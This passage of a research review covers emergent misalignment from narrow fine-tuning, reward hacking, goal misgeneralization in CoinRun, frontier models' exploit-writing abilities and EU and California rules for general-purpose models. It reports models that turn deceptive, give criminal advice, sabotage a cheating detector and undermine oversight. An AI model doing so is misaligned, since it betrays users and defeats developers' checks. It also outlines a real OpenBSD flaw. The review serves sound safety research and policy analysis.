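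Two controls narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The code alone therefore did not cause the effect. The model seems to have learned from the circumstances, in which an assistant harms a user who trusts it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers from any one field caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct answers did no harm. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. After training on bad advice about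 cars, the model was asked for quick ways to make money and gave suggestions such as robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme.

A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training reacted in much the same way, so safety training was not the explanation. A model can also become misaligned without seeing bad answers written by someone else. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded incorrect advice or insecure code, and it too became misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries very little information about what kind of assistant to be, so they suspect that the model already had some internal representation of bad behaviour, which the reward brought out.

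Only about 200 examples of secure code were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and harmless data from an unrelated field could also suppress it.

Real training is more likely to reward cheating than to reward deliberately bad advice. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, or getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to help build a detector for such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a milder effect when they rewarded cheating on real programming tasks. Their model became more deceptive and more willing to undermine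 oversight, but not malicious in general.

Anthropic's researchers tried several remedies. Ordinary safety training with conversations made the model behave well in conversations but left much of the misbehaviour in programming tasks. Preventing the cheating worked where the developer could manage it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting did not stop the cheating, but it reduced the spread to other misbehaviour by 75 to 90%. This matches Betley's control with the security class. In both cases the model still learned the act, but what spread to its other behaviour depended on whether the act betrayed the user or developer.

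### A persona, or ordinary generalisation?

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity in one layer of a network into a few active directions out of a large dictionary, here about 2.1 million. Researchers can often interpret a direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. The search took three steps:

1. They compared the misaligned models with the original GPT-4o on the same 44 questions, and listed the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most.
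2. They added each direction artificially to the original model's activity and recorded how misaligned its answers became.
3. They subtracted the most effective directions from the activity of the misaligned models, to see whether the answers improved.

Ten directions had a strong effect both ways. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and the simplest way for it to produce bad car advice is to become more like a character who would give it. That character would also have views about money and power. Some of the misaligned reasoning models wrote in their private reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy".

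*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar directions in four open-weight models. Adding one of them to a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these directions, they found stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 questions lay from the bad training data, then measured how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. More distant questions drew less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. Models that had not been fine-tuned showed almost no such relation. A model prompted to play an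 evil character didn't show it either, as one would expect if emergent misalignment were not a change of character.

They also kept the content of the training data and changed its form, for example by turning bad medical advice into short Python functions that returned the same advice. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. If a model simply inferred from the content that it was a villain, the form should matter much less.

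Last, they examine whether all misaligned models share one internal direction. They measured the similarity between directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In the open model Olmo, training on medical advice and training on financial advice gave similar directions (0.77), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its behaviour worse.

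The correlation is less precise than it looks, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the network layer that predicted best. They also used a language model to judge evil, and its scores agreed only moderately with their own (0.60). Still, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment spreads unevenly, and that a model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will spread.

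The two accounts are more compatible than Li and colleagues suggest. A model could learn a persona that spreads to other domains but appears less strongly on questions further from the training data. However, insecure code and medical advice produce unrelated directions in Olmo, which is evidence against one universal persona. A developer who relies on a single direction to detect misalignment could therefore miss some cases.

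### How well the effect replicates

Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment many times, at very different rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained versions of one model on bad medical, financial and sports advice and tested them on 168 questions from outside those domains. Between 27% and 35% of their answers were misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models and found the smallest overall effects in the two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, though newer models were not consistently safer.

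An average score can obscure a large change in one behaviour. Gemma's average shift towards misbehaviour was only 0.079, but its shift towards deception was 0.425, and deception rose in all eight models. Fine-tuning also made every model less coherent. Researchers usually exclude incoherent answers, so the misbehaviour rate for a badly damaged model may be based on an unrepresentative subset of its answers.

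The negative results so far cast more doubt on whether particular kinds of training cause broad misalignment than on whether the effect exists. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad answers written by people instead of by a model, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Artificial datasets repeat the same fault thousands of times and contain little else for a model to learn, so the rates of misalignment measured in experiments probably overstate the risk from ordinary, messy data.

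### The agent that ran past the coin

A system can also carry over a skill without the goal its developers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, the platform game built to test agents on new levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

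The reward was correct throughout, but reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same in training, so nothing in the agent's experience favoured the intended goal. An agent that couldn't jump would have lost reward on almost every level, so training strongly favoured learning that skill.

The agent failed less often as the researchers placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin after exploring levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there. An agent therefore does not always need extra information about the goal if it encounters cases in which the possible goals require different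 behavior.

### Do abilities or values generalise further?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that abilities generalise further than good behaviour. False beliefs and bad plans get corrected because they lead to failure whatever the system's goal is. Nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal, since a system can pursue it very successfully. As a system becomes more capable, its skills should therefore carry over to new situations, but the good behaviour it showed in training may not, as CoinRun illustrates on a small scale.

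Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, argued the opposite in 2024, that a language model should understand people's values in situations where it is still incompetent. He reasoned that judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, so a model should need less data to learn what people value than to learn how to provide it. Text is also full of human judgements about right and wrong, whereas many abilities require practice in the world.

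The CoinRun agent is a poor test of Millidge's claim, because it was trained without any text and had no information about why coins might matter. Language models are a better test, and their knowledge does seem to stay within the domain they were trained on, while behaviour learned in one domain spreads to others. A model trained without medical text scores at chance on medical exams, no matter how much biology text it was trained on. But training a model on a few thousand bad answers about car repair changes the financial advice it gives.

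This partly supports Millidge, since models evidently learn a broad representation of good and bad conduct from text, and 200 harmless examples can restore the good conduct. But his argument requires good conduct to be what generalizes, and bad conduct generalizes just as easily. Soares's argument still holds in the sense that a model can understand what people value and act against it, although emergent misalignment is a different failure from the one he describes. He expected abilities to advance without good behaviour keeping up, whereas here narrow training made behaviour worse while abilities stayed much the same.

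None of these experiments tests the case that concerns Soares most, in which a system becomes far more capable than it was during its safety training. The CoinRun results suggest that a model is more likely to learn the intended goal if training includes situations where pursuing that goal and pursuing a substitute lead to different behavior. A researcher can create those situations in CoinRun by moving the coin, but nobody has a list of the substitute goals that could be learned by a model that writes software and advises millions of people.

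## Developers' reports of unplanned abilities, and the rules for general-purpose models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. If that is right, one of the largest models gained a dangerous, unplanned ability through transfer. But the measurements of the ability are much firmer than the explanation of how it arose.

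### What Anthropic and a government institute measured

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working program that uses it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. They also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third level, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program, on ten targets.

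Mythos Preview's training data might have included descriptions of old flaws, so the researchers also had it look for zero-days, which are flaws that nobody has reported. It found one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data it has sent to another computer. A single message should never delete the only gap and add a new one, because the same number would have to be both below the gap and above all the data received so far. Mythos Preview found that a number about two billion away from the expected range would overflow the comparison and pass both checks, which crashes the machine.

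The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, it completed the attack in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

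The same improvement could produce both the rise from 16 steps to 22, which looks like steady progress, and the rise from 2 exploits to 181, which looks like a new ability. Suppose an exploit requires ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will succeed in 0.6% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in 60%. A sudden jump in a dangerous skill therefore doesn't necessarily mean the developer trained for it.

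### Why the explanation is harder to check

Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* does report large gains on many other tests. The explanation is plausible, since anyone fixing or exploiting a flaw must first find and understand it.

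However, "did not explicitly train" is ambiguous. The model almost certainly saw material on hacking, because the web contains decades of vulnerability reports and exploit write-ups. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made. Anthropic's wording is compatible with reinforcement learning on tasks such as finding and repairing flaws, a normal part of software engineering. If the model was trained that way, the exploits would be transfer from a very close domain, helped by whatever the model had read about hacking.

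The zero-days don't prove that the model's ability to find security flaws transferred from other domains. The model can't have memorised flaws that were previously unknown, but it may well have learned how to look for them from security material in its training data. To establish transfer, Anthropic would have to train the model again without that material. Researchers have done this with medicine in small models, but Anthropic has published no such experiment, and outsiders can't examine the training data. Anthropic also has an interest in presenting the ability as a by-product of a better model, though that explanation may still be true.

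OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) says that general improvements in the company's models were carrying over into other capabilities, and reports much stronger cybersecurity skills. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*, OpenAI said the next model was the first it had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. Any later improvement in cybersecurity skills could come from this training, from general progress or from both.

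### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets separate levels for each domain. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

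OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card* predicted from the trend that its models would soon reach the High level in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated a model as High for the first time, as a precaution and without definitive evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds OpenAI had set earlier on all three of its cyber tests, but it was hardly better than the model before it, doing equally well on hacking competitions and scoring 90% instead of 87% on flaws in web applications. *Model Evaluation*, by the outside security firm Irregular, found it materially similar to GPT-5.2 and reported that it completed none of the firm's longer attack scenarios.

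The change in September was much larger. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen some of these vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 browser vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026.

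OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives its scores on that version and on tests in other subjects, beside those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index of many tests | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Difficult science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Professional health questions | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Analysing programs without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
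| Exploits for recent browser vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 39.0% |

According to OpenAI's own figures, cyber skill rose steeply while several other scores barely moved. Although models' scores share a general factor, a forecaster who followed only the general index would have missed this change. OpenAI does not explain in the launch posts how much of the gain came from training on security tasks, so the posts are no better evidence of transfer than Anthropic's statement.

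### Looking for abilities one domain at a time

The developers of a chess program may be surprised by how well it plays, but they know from its purpose what it can do, so they don't need to test whether it can hack into a bank. With a general-purpose model, developers have to look for dangerous abilities one domain at a time. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High capability in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, but judged it below High in AI self-improvement. It used separate tests for each domain. For biology, OpenAI asked the model to find errors in laboratory procedures and compared its answers with those of scientists, a test that could not have measured its hacking ability.

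If a domain is not on the list, people may not notice when a model becomes dangerous in it. Developers also choose what the list includes. OpenAI, for example, removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies.

Testers can also miss an ability in a domain they do test, if they test too little. The AI Security Institute let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network, and its performance was still improving at that limit. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, for just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. A tester who could afford only ten runs would probably have concluded that OpenBSD was safe from the model.

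Such findings also go out of date quickly. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6 but predicted the next model's abilities poorly.

### Limiting access by domain

Anthropic initially dealt with the danger by restricting access to the whole model. It gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their software first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons for this restriction in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Everyone else therefore could not use the model for other subjects either.

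OpenAI instead released Astra widely and restricted it in one domain, cybersecurity. The public version reviews code for security flaws and writes patches, but refuses to write exploits, even to show that a flaw is real. A small group of testers got fuller access at first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak. To enforce the limits, OpenAI trains the model to refuse, runs separate classifiers to detect misuse, and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. In tests with prompts designed to get around the refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

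These limits leave the ability in the weights, whereas filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning it. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers and train away the refusals, so OpenAI announced stronger protection for the weights when it first suspected that Astra was Critical.

The boundary of a forbidden domain is also hard to draw. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could come from a user who wants to repair the code or one who wants to attack it. OpenAI therefore relies partly on knowing who is asking. It warns that its checks may block legitimate work, including some that seems unrelated to cybersecurity.

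### How European law defines a general-purpose model

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition does not depend on how a model acquired its abilities, so a model would qualify even if all its breadth came from coverage rather than transfer.

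The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) consider it unfeasible to list the tasks that a general-purpose model must perform. Instead, a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) objects that the term "significant generality" remains undefined.

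A common rule of thumb for the compute (the amount of calculation) needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in training. A model with one billion parameters reaches $10^{23}$ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, comes to about $3 \times 10^{23}$, just over the line. Gato comes to only about $4 \times 10^{21}$, although it learned 604 tasks. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the draft guidelines had proposed $10^{22}$. The Commission raised the figure because the examples below $10^{23}$ were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not consider typical of what the Act should cover.

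The test is only indicative, and what the model can actually do takes precedence. The guidelines give these examples, among others.

| What the model does | Training compute (FLOP) | Passes the test | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on broad web data | $10^{24}$ | yes | likely |
| Generates text, but only for a few tasks | $10^{22}$ | no | no |
| Transcribes speech | $10^{24}$ | yes | no |
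| Plays chess or video games | $10^{24}$ | no | no |
| Models the weather | $10^{24}$ | no | no |

A chess program such as AlphaZero does not meet the definition, however much compute its developers use, because it generates no language and does only one thing.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, all providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document how they built the model. If a model is trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, meaning that it is among the most capable models and could do harm on a large scale. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its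 model is not among the most capable, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The documentation covers the training process and data, and the Commission's AI Office can ask to see it. The office could therefore check a claim like Anthropic's more closely than outside researchers can. The public summary is unlikely to be detailed enough for such a check.

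A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold spares thousands of small firms those duties, and it is reasonable if a small amount of training changes a model only slightly. But in the experiments on emergent misalignment, training on a few thousand examples of bad code or bad advice changed a model's behaviour in unrelated subjects while using a tiny fraction of the original compute.

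### California's narrower law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, if their training used more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The main duties fall on developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All developers of covered models must report serious safety incidents to the state.

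The dangers listed in the California law include expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control, where any of these could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The European rules are stricter. They require developers to reduce systemic risks to an acceptable level, while California mostly requires them to disclose and follow their own standards. Both laws use a model's breadth and compute to determine which developers must look for dangers.

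### Is compute a good stand-in for generality?

The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy". One of its examples is a transcription model, which can use ten times the threshold and still be narrow. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, because better data and methods let small models outperform larger ones. Training compute also doesn't account for how a model is used after training. Mythos Preview got further in the simulated attack when it could write more, with no further training.

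Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had argued earlier the same year that compute works well as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and it is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%. Heim and Koessler accept that compute alone should not determine which precautions a model needs. I think they are right. Among models trained on broad data, more compute usually brings better scores in most subjects, so a threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has to run tests. It can't replace the tests, because it doesn't show which abilities have grown.

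A more serious objection is that narrow models can be dangerous too. In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company described what happened when they reversed a setting in a program that designs molecules, so that it sought toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute, generates DNA sequences. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which by the same rule of thumb took about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 20 times the Commission's threshold. Because it generates no language and works only in biology, it probably falls outside the European definition. (Its developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data.)

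One reply is that lawmakers can regulate such tools by name, because their purpose indicates the danger. A 2023 US executive order, for example, required developers to report on most models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but lowered the threshold to $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Another reply is that the two kinds of model pose different risks. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, argued in 2023 that language models could increase the number of people able to cause harm, while biological design tools could increase the harm that experts can cause. That is a good reason to treat them differently, as long as using a design tool takes expertise. This reason weakens as general-purpose models learn to operate specialised software, because a user without the expertise could then ask a general-purpose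 model to run the design tool.
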